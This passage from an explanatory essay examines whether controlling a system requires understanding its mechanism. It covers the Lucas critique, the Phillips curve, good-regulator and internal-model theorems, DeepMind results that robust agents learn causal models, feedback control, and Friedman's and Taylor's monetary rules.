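This can happen wherever a controller works well. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) lists cruise control and the regulation of body temperature in mammals as everyday examples of control systems.

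### When the system reacts to the policy

People often change their behaviour in response to a policy, whereas a car's engine does not change when the driver adopts a new plan. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a machine learning textbook, describes the English window tax. In 1696 King William III wanted to tax people by their wealth. An income tax seemed too unpopular, so he taxed houses by their number of windows, which had been a fair sign of wealth. Owners bricked up their windows, and in Edinburgh builders built a whole row of houses without bedroom windows. The number of windows became a worse guide to wealth because the government had begun to base a tax on it.

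In a 1976 article, the economist Robert Lucas made this kind of problem a general objection to the economic models of his day. He argued that the equations in those models summarise people's decisions, and that people decide differently when policy changes. He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models" (quoted in Marcellino and Salmon, 2001, *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*). A model fitted to data from the old policy is therefore a poor guide to the new one.

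Marcellino and Salmon set out the standard form of the argument in three equations, which a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose households borrow 2 per cent less next year for every percentage point by which they expect next year's interest rates to be above normal. Under the old policy, 80 per cent of any rise in rates remains a year later. A one-point rise today therefore leads households to expect rates to be 0.8 points higher next year, and they borrow 1.6 per cent less. An economist who studies the data finds that borrowing falls by 1.6 per cent after a one-point rise and treats this as the effect of a rate rise.

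The central bank now decides to reverse its rises quickly, so that only 20 per cent of a rise remains after a year. Once households understand this, a one-point rise reduces borrowing by just 0.4 per cent. The economist's model still predicts 1.6 per cent, four times the actual effect. The households' rule, borrowing 2 per cent less for each expected point, has not changed. The 1.6 per cent was a derived relation, the product of that rule and the central bank's past behaviour.

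### The Phillips curve

Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, gives the Phillips curve as the classic case. William Phillips, an economist who studied British wages, had observed that inflation tended to be high when unemployment was low. In the 1960s many economists read this as a menu from which a government could choose a little more inflation in return for less unemployment. A simple version of the curve, with all figures in per cent, is:

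inflation = expected inflation − 0.5 × (unemployment − 5)

The 5 is the "natural" rate of unemployment, at which inflation matches what people expected. If people always expect 2 per cent inflation, holding unemployment at 3 per cent gives inflation of 2 − 0.5 × (3 − 5) = 3 per cent. One extra point of inflation seems worth accepting to cut unemployment by two points.

But people who live with 3 per cent inflation are unlikely to go on expecting 2. Suppose they expect whatever inflation was last year. In the first year of the policy inflation is 3 per cent, as before. In the second year people expect 3, so inflation is 4, and it rises by a point every year after that:

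| Year of the policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation if people always expect 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Inflation if people expect last year's rate | 3% | 4% | 5% | 7% | 12% |

When unemployment is at 7 per cent, inflation falls by a point a year, so bringing inflation back down after five years of unemployment at 3 per cent takes five years at 7 per cent.

Friedman made this argument in a lecture that he published in 1968, using the same target of 3 per cent unemployment. In a blog post for the article's fiftieth anniversary, the economist Cochrane stresses how bold it was, because the correlation in the US data up to then was very strong and Friedman's case against it was largely theoretical. Friedman reasoned that workers and firms would have no reason to work or produce more once they saw that wages and prices were all rising together.

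Events over the next few years supported him. In official US figures, unemployment stayed between 3.5 and 3.8 per cent from 1966 to 1969, while consumer price inflation rose from 2.9 to 5.5 per cent, close to the one point a year in the example. In 1975 unemployment was 8.5 per cent and inflation 9.1 per cent, a combination that did not fit the old curve. Postrel (2003) recalls in *Rethinking Milton Friedman* that this "stagflation" puzzled most economists. Oil prices had roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, so expectations cannot account for all of the later inflation. The late 1960s are cleaner evidence, because inflation rose at almost constant unemployment before the oil shock.

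This is the best case so far for the textbook's view, because reasoning about the mechanism led to the right conclusion when past cases suggested the opposite.

However, Friedman's reasoning about other parts of the mechanism did less well. He thought people's expectations might take decades to adjust fully, but they adjusted much faster. He also wanted the Federal Reserve to steer by the quantity of money. When it arguably tried this in the early 1980s, Cochrane writes, the speed at which money circulated changed at once, and another historical correlation failed. Friedman also did not think a central bank could know the natural rate of unemployment. In the example, if that rate is really 6 percent and the bank aims for 5 percent, inflation rises by half a point a year even though the bank has the right equation.

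The assumption that people expect last year's inflation is also only a pattern from the past. Lucas assumed that people use all the information they have, including their knowledge of policy. If they foresee inflation correctly, expected and actual inflation are equal, and unemployment in the equation is then 5 whatever the central bank does. Cochrane warns that slow adjustment of expectations may be a pattern of the 1970s, just as no adjustment was a pattern of the 1960s, and that policymakers should not rely on it too heavily.

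The curve has since changed again. From 2008 to 2018, US unemployment jumped and came back down while inflation hardly moved. Cochrane concludes that there was never much of a reliable relation. An economist at the Federal Reserve replied to him that a flat curve is an opportunity, because a little more inflation would bring a large fall in unemployment. A supporter of the thermostat argument would say that inflation hardly moved because the bank had done its job. We can't tell from the data for those years who is right, for the same reason that the passenger can't find the value of *a*.

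### How much the critique matters in practice

Lucas accepted that the models he criticised could forecast well in the short term, but he held that this success had no bearing on whether they could compare policies. In the borrowing example, the estimate of 1.6 gives good forecasts as long as the central bank keeps to its old habits, and the forecaster never has to think about expectations. So derived relations are enough for someone who only needs to predict a system under its usual management, but they can fail when the forecaster's advice changes that management.

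Economists can test how often policy changes are large enough to spoil a model. They can look for a date when a central bank clearly began to behave differently and check whether the numbers in their equations changed at the same time. Marcellino and Salmon cite work by Favero and Hendry (1992) and by Ericsson and Irons (1995) that used such evidence to challenge the Lucas critique, and they called the critique's validity an open question. In their view, many economists accepted it almost without question and many others ignored it.

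Marcellino and Salmon also object to the theory. Lucas assumes that people choose the best response to the policy they face, without planning for it to change. They argue that rational people would know that governments sometimes change policy and would have allowed for this in their original plans, so a new policy would not make them plan again from scratch.

Their other argument comes from control engineering. Engineers often prefer a "robust" rule, which works reasonably well across a range of conditions, to one that is perfect for a single set of conditions and poor for the rest. If people choose their rules in this way, a new policy within the range they expected gives them no reason to change. For example, a landlord who has tied the rent to the price index needs no new contract when inflation rises from 2 to 4 per cent, but may ask for payment in another currency when it reaches 50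 per cent. Marcellino and Salmon accept that the critique applies again once a policy falls outside the range people had prepared for. Their article is theoretical, so it does not establish whether real households and firms are robust in this sense.

A simple correlation may fail even if people are robust, meaning that they keep following the same rules when policy changes. In the Phillips curve example, people expect last year's inflation throughout, yet the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment still disappears. The argument from robustness supports relying on a model that contains people's actual rules, but it gives little support for relying on the correlation alone.

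### Four causes of failure

These examples involve four separate causes, which call for different remedies:

| Cause | In the car | In the economy | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | The first hill after tests on the flat | Gas prices far above any in the data | More varied data, or knowledge of how the missing factor acts |
| A changed part | The engine loses half its power | Electricity prices reach consumers faster than before | Finding the part and measuring it again |
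| A system that reacts to the policy | None, since engines have no expectations | Workers come to expect the inflation that the policy creates | Knowledge of how people decide |
| A record flattened by good control | Constant speed on a hilly road | Stable inflation under an active central bank | An intervention, or a case where control failed |

In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues name only one source of new situations, "shocks outside the central bank's control". These shocks can bring unfamiliar inputs, damage part of the system, or do both at once, as in the inflation surge of 2021–22. The other two causes arise from what the controller does, so a central bank could run into them even without shocks.

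This is a stronger case against relying on experience than the one in the textbook. The textbook objects that the market's history is too short, which suggests that a longer one would be enough. A longer history does help with unfamiliar inputs if it is more varied, but no record of an old policy, however long, shows how people would respond to a policy that nobody has tried. Similarly, if the car's speed stays perfectly steady, the passenger learns no more about the pedal in a hundred years than in an hour.

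Understanding is not always the remedy. A single new measurement restored the driver's equation after the engine fault, and the passenger learned from one deliberate push on the pedal what could not be learned from years of watching. Knowing the mechanism helped mainly by showing where to measure or push. Hardt and Recht describe a similar shift within economics. After Lucas, economists tried to rebuild their models on individual decisions, and much of the field has since turned to experiments and other ways of measuring causes directly.

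The computer scientist Judea Pearl compares two travellers to show what knowledge of a mechanism adds. One has a map, and the other has only a list of left and right turns. Both arrive if the roads are clear. If a road is blocked, the list is useless from that point on, but the traveller with the map can work out another route. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017) reports this comparison from Pearl's *The Book of Why*.

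Writing a separate list for every possible combination of blockages would take too many lists. Just 20 streets that may each be open or closed have 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. In Darwiche's own example, someone blows air into a balloon, which raises a lever. Enough measurements will give a formula that predicts the lever's height from the amount of air. But the formula can't predict what happens if somebody pinches the balloon, because it doesn't include the balloon.

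The map still works when one street closes because the other streets stay where they were. In the terms used for the car, the map is a collection of structural relations, and the list of turns is derived from them. But the map is wrong if the streets have moved since it was printed, and it does not show the traffic jam that forms when every driver takes the same detour.

Pearl claims that whatever does the thinking, "computer or human", must have a causal model it can consult to work out what would happen in situations it has never met. This differs from the textbook's claim that *people* must know what is happening in the system. A navigation program that stores the map can find a way round the blocked road for a passenger who has never looked at the map.

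## Whether a good controller must contain a model

Pearl's claim about the map has a counterpart in mathematics. Since 1970, researchers in control theory and AI have tried to prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. A proof would support the first step of the textbook's argument, that a controller uses knowledge of the mechanism to steer. The theorems concern an *internal model*, a representation of the system or its disturbances inside the controller, whether or not anyone understands it.

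### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument that a good controller needs a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Designers of regulators, such as those for air traffic, had treated making a model as one option among several. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that a model is necessary.

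In their setup, disturbances act on a system, a regulator chooses an action, and the disturbances and the action together determine an outcome. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, the disturbances include the wind, the light and the angle of the bird's flight. The regulator is the hunter's brain, and the good outcome is a hit.

Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, a number that shows how widely they scatter. If each outcome has probability *p*, then:

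entropy = sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all outcomes

An outcome that never varies has an entropy of 0 bits, and three equally likely outcomes have an entropy of about 1.58 bits. The best regulator makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible.

Suppose a room faces three kinds of weather, all equally likely, and its regulator has three settings. The table gives the resulting temperature in degrees:

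| | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Mild day | 26 | 20 | 14 |
| Hot day | 32 | 26 | 20 |

A regulator that always stays off produces 14, 20 and 26 degrees equally often, so the entropy is 1.58 bits. One that heats on cold days, stays off on mild days and cools on hot days produces 20 degrees every time, so the entropy is 0.

The proof starts from a regulator that sometimes acts at random. Suppose it behaves perfectly on cold and hot days, but on mild days tosses a coin to decide whether to heat or stay off. The room is then at 20 degrees five times in six and at 26 degrees one time in six, with an entropy of 0.65 bits. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers entropy, so the regulator would do better if it always stayed off on mild days. The same reasoning works for any table, so a regulator that mixes two actions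 with different outcomes in the same state can't be the best.

If two actions lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random does no harm, but Conant and Ashby call it unnecessarily complex. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always takes the same action in the same state. Its behaviour is a mapping from states to actions, such as heating when it is cold, switching off when it is mild and cooling when it is hot. They call this mapping a model of the system.

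### Why the title claims more than the proof

A mapping can be much less than a model in the ordinary sense. Suppose a deep cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather if the heating stays off. The best regulator is then a switch glued to "off". It assigns the same action to every state, so it counts as a model of the weather, although it holds no information about it.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) writes that the title and summary of the original Good Regulator paper may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. Under the theorem, he notes, even a regulator that only copies the state of a complicated system would count as a model of it. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so it doesn't have to infer anything.

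Entropy is also an odd measure of success, because a regulator that kept the room at 35 degrees every day would score as well as one that kept it at 20.

The most serious weakness for the textbook's argument is that the mapping covers only the states already in the table, so it has no entry for a kind of weather the room has never faced. Conant and Ashby's "model" is more like Pearl's list of turns than his map.

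Conant and Ashby accept that a regulator can be equally successful without being a model, but only if it is needlessly complex. They also say that a model may arise without anybody building it, having "simply developed as the regulator was improved". Training might produce a model in a neural network in the same way. So even on their reading of the theorem, nobody has to know the model.

### A repaired version

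Wentworth first considers a regulator that sees only some evidence about the system, such as a thermometer reading or frost on a window. The best simple regulator then behaves *as if* it had worked out how likely each state is and chosen its action from those probabilities alone. It need not calculate them internally, because a rule such as "heat if the window is frosty" may give exactly the same actions. Wentworth proved this "as if" result for a regulator that maximises an expected payoff, but was unsure whether it held for one that minimises entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later supplied a proof for an entropy-minimising regulator with imperfect knowledge.

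To force a model into the regulator, Wentworth adds four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two rounds, and the regulator must store what it needs from the first.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later information can set many different tasks. Whenever two pieces of early evidence imply different probabilities for the system's state, at least one possible task has a different best action under each.

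For example, a farmer reads several weather reports in the evening and leaves a short note for a worker, who learns the next day's job only in the morning. If the job is always to cover the hay when rain is more likely than not, the note needs only a yes or a no. But the worker may instead have to cancel a fair if the chance of rain is above 60 per cent, or move machinery if it is above 35 per cent. With enough possible jobs, the note has to give the probability itself. If it didn't distinguish 30 from 40 per cent, the worker wouldn't know whether to move the machinery. The note can leave out which newspaper printed the forecast, because no job depends on it.

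Under these conditions, the stored information is equivalent to the full set of probabilities for the system's states, given the early evidence. This deserves the name "model" much more than a glued switch does. The theorem does not specify how the regulator encodes the information, so the farmer could write the note in a cipher that only the worker can read.

The result's conditions exclude a thermostat, which has one task and needs to store almost nothing. They also exclude any real driver, human or artificial, because none makes the best possible decision every time.

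### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more exact result about feedback rules, which set the next action from the gap between the outcome and the target. Conant and Ashby had called feedback "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because the controller can react only after an error appears. The engineers asked what a feedback controller needs for that error to then shrink to zero.

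The simplified car with speed = 2 × throttle − 10 × slope shows why it needs something beyond the current error. The target is 100 km/h, and the car meets a steady slope of 4, on which it needs a throttle of 70 instead of the usual 50. One possible rule is:

throttle = 50 + 0.25 × error

This rule settles at about 73 km/h. It can't reach 100, because at 100 the error would be zero and the throttle would fall back to 50. A second rule adds each correction to the throttle already in use:

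new throttle = old throttle + 0.25 × error

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | 50 | 60 | 65 | 67.5 | 70 |
| Speed | 60 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 100 |

Engineers call this integral action, because the controller adds up past errors. When the error reaches zero, the stored throttle setting stays at 70 and keeps cancelling the effect of the hill. The store produces a constant signal without any input, just as the hill produces a constant disturbance, and in this sense it is an internal model of constant disturbances.

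Other disturbances require different generators. If the road gets steeper by one point at every step, the second rule always lags, and the car settles at 80 km/h. To remove that error, the controller must also store the rate at which the throttle has to increase. For evenly spaced hills, it needs an oscillator that runs at the same frequency as the hills.

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved the general rule for linear systems, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes. They showed that a controller that keeps working after small changes in the system's parameters must use feedback from the controlled variable and must contain, inside the feedback loop, a model of the process that generates the disturbances and targets. Later versions don't require linear equations. Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal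 Model Principle*, derived one for abstract automata, and Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, developed one from sets and functions.

The principle supports the textbook's first step less than its name suggests. The second rule contains a model of the hill's steadiness but not of the engine, and it does not use the numbers 2 and 10. If wear reduces the engine factor from 2 to 1.8, the throttle settles at about 78 instead of 70, and the car still reaches 100 km/h.

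The designer still needs to know that pressing the pedal raises the speed, roughly how strongly, and what kind of disturbance to expect. A different kind of disturbance leaves some error. That error may be harmless, because the principle is a requirement for cancelling a disturbance completely, and a car that stays within 2 km/h of its target is usually good enough.

### Models that an observer supplies

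Researchers in artificial life, who build simple lifelike systems, know of many machines that do their job with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues reconcile these machines with the idea that every good regulator has a model in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). Their theorem covers any agent (anything that senses and acts), as long as the agent and its surroundings follow fixed rules in discrete steps.

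An observer chooses a *good set*, the situations that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a *regulating set*, a group of situations that the agent and its surroundings never leave once they are in it.

For example, suppose a thermostat should keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees. Heating raises the temperature by one degree per step, and without heating it falls by one. The thermostat switches off at 21 and on at 19. The room and the thermostat then cycle through four situations, which make up the regulating set: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

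The observer can now use this set to assign "beliefs" to the thermostat. The thermostat is on only at 19 or 20 degrees, so the observer interprets "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20. Likewise, the observer interprets "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thinks the room is at 19 or 20, turns on the heating and then reads 21 should conclude that it is at 21, which is consistent with the belief assigned to "off". The theorem also allows an agent to forget. After a reading of 20, the thermostat stays on, and its "belief" is again only that the room is at 19 or 20.

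Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, and that any agent that fits such an interpretation is a good regulator. The result doesn't require the regulator to be simple or to observe everything. But the model depends partly on the observer, who decides where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how it does it, so two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat.

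The theorem also covers a doorstop, which has only one state, so its one "belief", that the door is in some acceptable position, never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects is at the other extreme. An observer would attribute to the detective beliefs that change with every clue and reflect real knowledge of the case. A controller can succeed with either kind of belief, so success alone does not show that it contains a useful model. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always begin by building a model.

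### Recovering a causal model from a robust agent

A doorstop works as long as nobody changes its task. The more demanding theorems concern agents that cope with many changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, measure how well an agent copes by its regret:

regret = expected payoff of the best possible policy − expected payoff of the agent's policy

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so an agent with zero regret does as well as anyone could with the same information. Richens and Everitt, who work at Google DeepMind, proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The lower the regret, the more accurate the model. They make these main assumptions:

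- The agent does well after any *local* intervention on any relevant variable, and after any random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention fixes or shifts a variable without regard to the others.
- The agent knows what has changed, but it can't practise under the new conditions.
- Its decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment on which its payoff depends.
- The best decision depends on how likely the different states of the environment are.

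If an agent needs a causal model even when it knows what has changed, it also needs one when it has to discover the change itself, because that task is harder.

The proof is a procedure for recovering the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a car chooses only between driving fast and driving slowly, with these payoffs:

| | Dry road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 1 | −3 |
| Drive slowly | 0 | 0 |

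An engineer wants to know what probability the car's policy assigns to ice on an ungritted road. She knows the payoffs but can't inspect the policy. She describes a lottery to the car: with probability *q* the road is ungritted, and otherwise it has been completely dried. If an ungritted road is icy with probability *p*, driving fast has an expected payoff of 1 − 4*pq*. The car should drive fast if this is positive and slowly if it is negative.

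The engineer raises *q* step by step, and the car starts driving slowly at *q* = 0.625. At that point 4*pq* = 1, so *p* = 0.4. A similar lottery, with gritted roads and deliberately iced ones, gives a 10 per cent chance of ice after gritting. Since setting the grit changes the chance of ice, grit must be a cause of ice in the model. If 20 per cent of untouched roads are icy in the model, then two-thirds of all untouched roads must have grit. The engineer has now recovered the whole model, including its probabilities and the direction of cause and effect, by observing only whether the car drives slowly.

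Richens and Everitt proved that this works for almost all environments of the kind they describe. The exceptions depend on finely balanced numbers. If the agent has a little regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the procedure may miss weak causal links. They also ran the procedure on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments to measure how its errors vary with regret.

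This turns Pearl's claim about the map into a theorem, but only under strict conditions. A car that can handle rain and snow, but not every possible intervention on the road, need not have the whole model, and Richens and Everitt expect such an agent to have learned only part of it.

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment rules out most control problems. Steering a car, for example, changes where the car is. Yamin, Deka and colleagues report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions in which actions change the environment.

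### Agents with many goals

An agent may also face new goals in an unchanged world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that receive goals with several steps, such as "fetch the part, then fit it, then test the machine". Here a world model is a set of probabilities for what happens after each action in each state. They assumed that the agent sees the whole state, that the world has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change.

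Again, the questioner recovers the model from either-or choices. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times and can commit to one of two goals: the door opens at most 60 times, or it opens more than 60 times. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. The questioner repeats the choice with other numbers to find where the robot's answer changes. If it changes at about 70, the robot's policy contains the information that the door opens on about 70 per cent of pushes.

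Richens and colleagues also proved a limit on the error. Let *p* be the true probability of some event, *n* the greatest number of steps in the agent's goals, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Then:

error ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Steps in the goal | Agent succeeds 90% as often as the best | Agent succeeds 10% as often as the best |
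|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that often fails must have learned a fairly accurate model if it can pursue very long goals at all. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

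Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next action, even though nobody could determine any of the world's probabilities from its policy. If the robot only ever has to choose between pushing and pulling the door, it only needs to know which works better. Pushing is the right choice whether pushing works 98 per cent of the time and pulling 97, or pushing works 2 per cent of the time and pulling 1.

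The two DeepMind theorems differ in what an agent must know. An agent that pursues new goals in a fixed world needs to know which events follow which. If the world may change, the agent also needs to know, when events occur together, which one causes the other. This difference matches the earlier distinction between derived and structural relations.

### What an agent must remember

Both theorems rely on someone questioning the agent and telling it the current goal or change. But a car often has to discover for itself that the road has become slippery. In a June 2026 paper, Yamin and colleagues studied what such an agent must remember. They proved that if two environments require different actions in the same visible situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that situation with different memories in each. For example, a car that may reach the same bend on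 ice or on a dry road needs some memory of how its tyres gripped earlier.

They tested this in a small simulated world. A corridor leads to a fork, and the goal lies at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half the cases the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and nothing in the corridor reveals this. The agent has to try one direction, see where it moves and remember the result. The researchers trained each kind of agent eight times:

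| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Remembers the last few steps | 88% |
| Network with a learned memory of places visited | 75% |
| The same, with its own past actions added | 78% |
| No memory, but told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |

The agent without memory did worse than a coin toss because it was often still at the fork when time ran out. Missing information does not explain all of the learned-memory agents' shortfall. A network of the same kind that received the answer directly still succeeded only 78 per cent of the time, which suggests that it was hard to train.

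Yamin and colleagues then tried to read from each agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, their readings were no better than chance. After the agents with memory had tried an arm and returned, the readings were right 97 to 100 per cent of the time.

The agents' memory had to record only the one difference that affected the choice, not a complete model of the world. A second theorem gives conditions under which someone could reconstruct from an agent's memory what each action would do next. For this, the memory must contain enough to predict how well the agent would do on a suitable range of test goals.

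### From the controller's model to a person's understanding

These theorems differ, but they all imply that the controller contains a model, and none requires that a person understand it. A network that drove well through every change of road and weather could meet Richens and Everitt's conditions. It would then contain an approximate causal model of driving, even if its engineers saw only billions of weights. Like the farmer's note, the network would have to hold certain information but could encode it in any form.

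The textbook's first step therefore holds only in a narrower form. A controller needs a model of the conditions it will face if it must handle many new ones without practice. But the fourth step requires a person to have this knowledge, and none of the theorems supports that requirement. A self-driving car, for example, can contain the model it needs even if people don't understand how the car works.

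Richens and Everitt write that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean that the controller has learned a causal model. They recognize that people may not share this understanding. One of their examples is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins accurately but, according to a 2022 study they cite, has not improved understanding of how proteins fold. They hope that people can extract a readable causal model from any controller that is capable and robust enough.

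Such a model would describe the road and the weather, not the network's own mechanism, but it could still help with repairs. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure can recover an agent's view of the world, even a mistaken one, if the agent acts nearly optimally given that view. In the road example, a car that wrongly treated gritted roads as never icy would change its choice in the lottery at *q* = 0.75 instead of 0.83. The engineer could find the mistake without inspecting the network's weights. But she would need to know which variables to ask about, and the car would have to respond sensibly to the descriptions. A car that behaves erratically in snow may not.

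The theorems also apply to people. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions at once, without experimenting, she needs to know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and symptoms. The theorems come closest to the textbook's conclusion when applied to an engineer who repairs a self-driving car. She is also a controller, and the system she controls is the network. If she had to choose the right repair after any possible change, without testing it first, the extended theorem suggests she would need a causal model of the network's behaviour.

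Engineers rarely work under that restriction. They can retrain the network, test it on snowy roads and undo the change if it makes things worse, but the theorem doesn't allow this trial and error. The model they need may also be coarse. It could link the number of snow pictures in the training data to errors in snow without describing any neurons. The theorem applies most directly to repairs that engineers must get right the first time, such as one for an emergency they can't stage.

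## How systems are controlled without knowledge of their mechanism

Feedback is the main reason to doubt that control needs understanding. An engineer uses feedback when they try a repair, look at the result and try again. A feedback rule can often remove the effect of a shock that the controller neither foresaw nor understands.

The driver kept adding 0.25 points of throttle for each km/h he was below his target speed. This cut his shortfall on the hill from 40 km/h to 20, then 10, then 5, though he never learned the slope. The same rule would work against a headwind or with a caravan behind him, and he would not need to know which of these had slowed the car.

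The error halves because each point of throttle adds 2 km/h, so a correction of 0.25 points per km/h recovers half of what is missing. The 0.25 is the *gain*, the size of the correction for each unit of error. In general:

new error = (1 − gain × response) × old error

The error shrinks whenever the gain times the response is between 0 and 2. With a gain of 0.25, the driver therefore reaches 100 km/h as long as each point of throttle adds between 0 and 8 km/h. The same rule would still work if the engine's power halved or tripled.

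Marcellino and Salmon compare this with a controller who calculates the action once, from assumed values. If the controls are 20 per cent weaker than assumed, the outcome stays 20 per cent below the target. The driver's integral action removes this error however strong or weak the controls are, as long as they push in the expected direction and the corrections settle down.

Engineers use the PID controller, which reacts to the present error, the sum of past errors and how fast the error is changing. *Learning by Doing* (Weichwald, Mogensen and colleagues, 2022) gives it as an example of control without an explicit model of the system.

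### What the driver still has to know

The driver must know which way the control works. If pressing the pedal slowed the car, gain times response would be −0.5, and the error would grow from 40 to 60 and then 90. People reversing with a trailer for the first time make this mistake. They turn the wheel as they would without a trailer, the trailer swings the other way, and each correction increases the error.

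The driver also needs an accurate speedometer. If it reads 10 km/h too high, feedback will bring the reading to 100 while the car travels at 90, and the driver can't detect the error just by following the feedback rule.

Delay is harder to deal with. Suppose a gentle slope costs 4 km/h and the driver uses a gain of 0.75, so that gain times response is 1.5. The table gives the error at each step, with minus signs where the car is too fast:

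| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1.5, car responds at once | 4 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| Product 1.5, car responds one step late | 4 | 4 | −2 | −8 | −5 | 7 | 14.5 |
| Product 0.5, car responds one step late | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the second row the driver sees no improvement at step 1, so he presses harder, and then both corrections arrive. By step 6 the error is more than three times its original size. A delay of one step lowers the limit on gain times response from 2 to 1, and a delay of two steps lowers it to about 0.62. A driver who doesn't know the delay can protect himself by using a small gain, but recovery will be slow.

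Feedback also requires errors that the system can survive. A controller can try again a second after a car loses 40 km/h on a hill, but it may have no chance to correct a missed bend on a mountain road.

With feedback, people can control a system without knowing its mechanism if they know the direction of their action's effect, a limit on its strength and roughly how long it takes to appear. Most drivers learn these things about a car in an hour, but central banks have needed much longer to learn them about the economy.

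### Friedman's fixed rule

In the 1960s many economists hoped to steady the economy with methods from control engineering. Milton Friedman objected that policymakers did not know enough about short-run economic relations to do this, as Jefferson (2024), then vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, recalls in his speech *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*.

Friedman's main worry was delay. He thought a change in policy took six to fifteen months to affect the economy, while the Federal Reserve reacted to current conditions. *Making Milton Friedman's Monetarism Relevant Again* (Hetzel, 2025) quotes a 1967 magazine column in which Friedman predicted that the Federal Reserve would keep stepping too hard on the brake until a recession was unmistakable, and then step too hard on the accelerator. The driver in the second row of the table does the same.

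His remedy was to give up feedback. The central bank would let the quantity of money grow at a fixed rate, for example 4 per cent a year, whatever happened to prices or jobs. The reasoning rests on an identity in which velocity is the number of times a unit of money changes hands in a year:

money growth + velocity growth = inflation + output growth

If output grows by 3 per cent a year and velocity stays constant, money growth of 4 per cent gives inflation of 1 per cent. The central bank needs no forecast and no estimate of the natural rate of unemployment. Clarida (2026) contrasts this with setting an interest rate, which requires the bank to estimate the "neutral" rate, the one that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy.

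But the rule works only if velocity is steady. If velocity falls by 3 per cent in a year, the same money growth gives inflation of −2 per cent, and a bank that follows the rule does not respond. In the United States, velocity became unpredictable in the early 1980s. Hetzel attributes this to large swings in interest rates and to computers, which made it easy to move savings between bank deposits and other investments. When a weak economy pushed market rates down, banks were slow to cut the rates they paid on deposits, so savings moved into deposits. The usual measure of money, M1, then grew faster as the economy slowed, the reverse of its earlier behaviour.

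Jefferson concludes that Friedman was right about the importance of uncertainty but that his rule fared less well. The rule required very little knowledge, all of it about one derived relation, and included no way to correct errors once that relation failed.

### The Taylor rule

The rule that took its place in economists' discussions brings feedback back. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, wanted a simple guide for a central bank that could not follow any formula mechanically. Nakamura, Riblier and Steinsson (2025), in *Beyond the Taylor Rule*, give it in this form, with everything in per cent:

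interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and its potential output, the most it can produce without pushing up inflation. The first 2 is the neutral interest rate with inflation subtracted, and the second is the inflation target. When inflation is on target and there is no output gap, the rule gives a rate of 4 per cent. If inflation rises to 3 per cent and there is still no gap, the rule gives 5.5 per cent.

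The rate thus rises by 1.5 points for each point of inflation. The essential part, known as the Taylor principle, is that the rate rises by more than inflation does. People decide whether to borrow by looking at the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. Suppose inflation rises by two points and the bank raises its rate by 1.6. Borrowing is then 0.4 points cheaper in real terms, even though the bank raised its rate. Demand rises and pushes inflation up further, so the bank's correction has the wrong sign.

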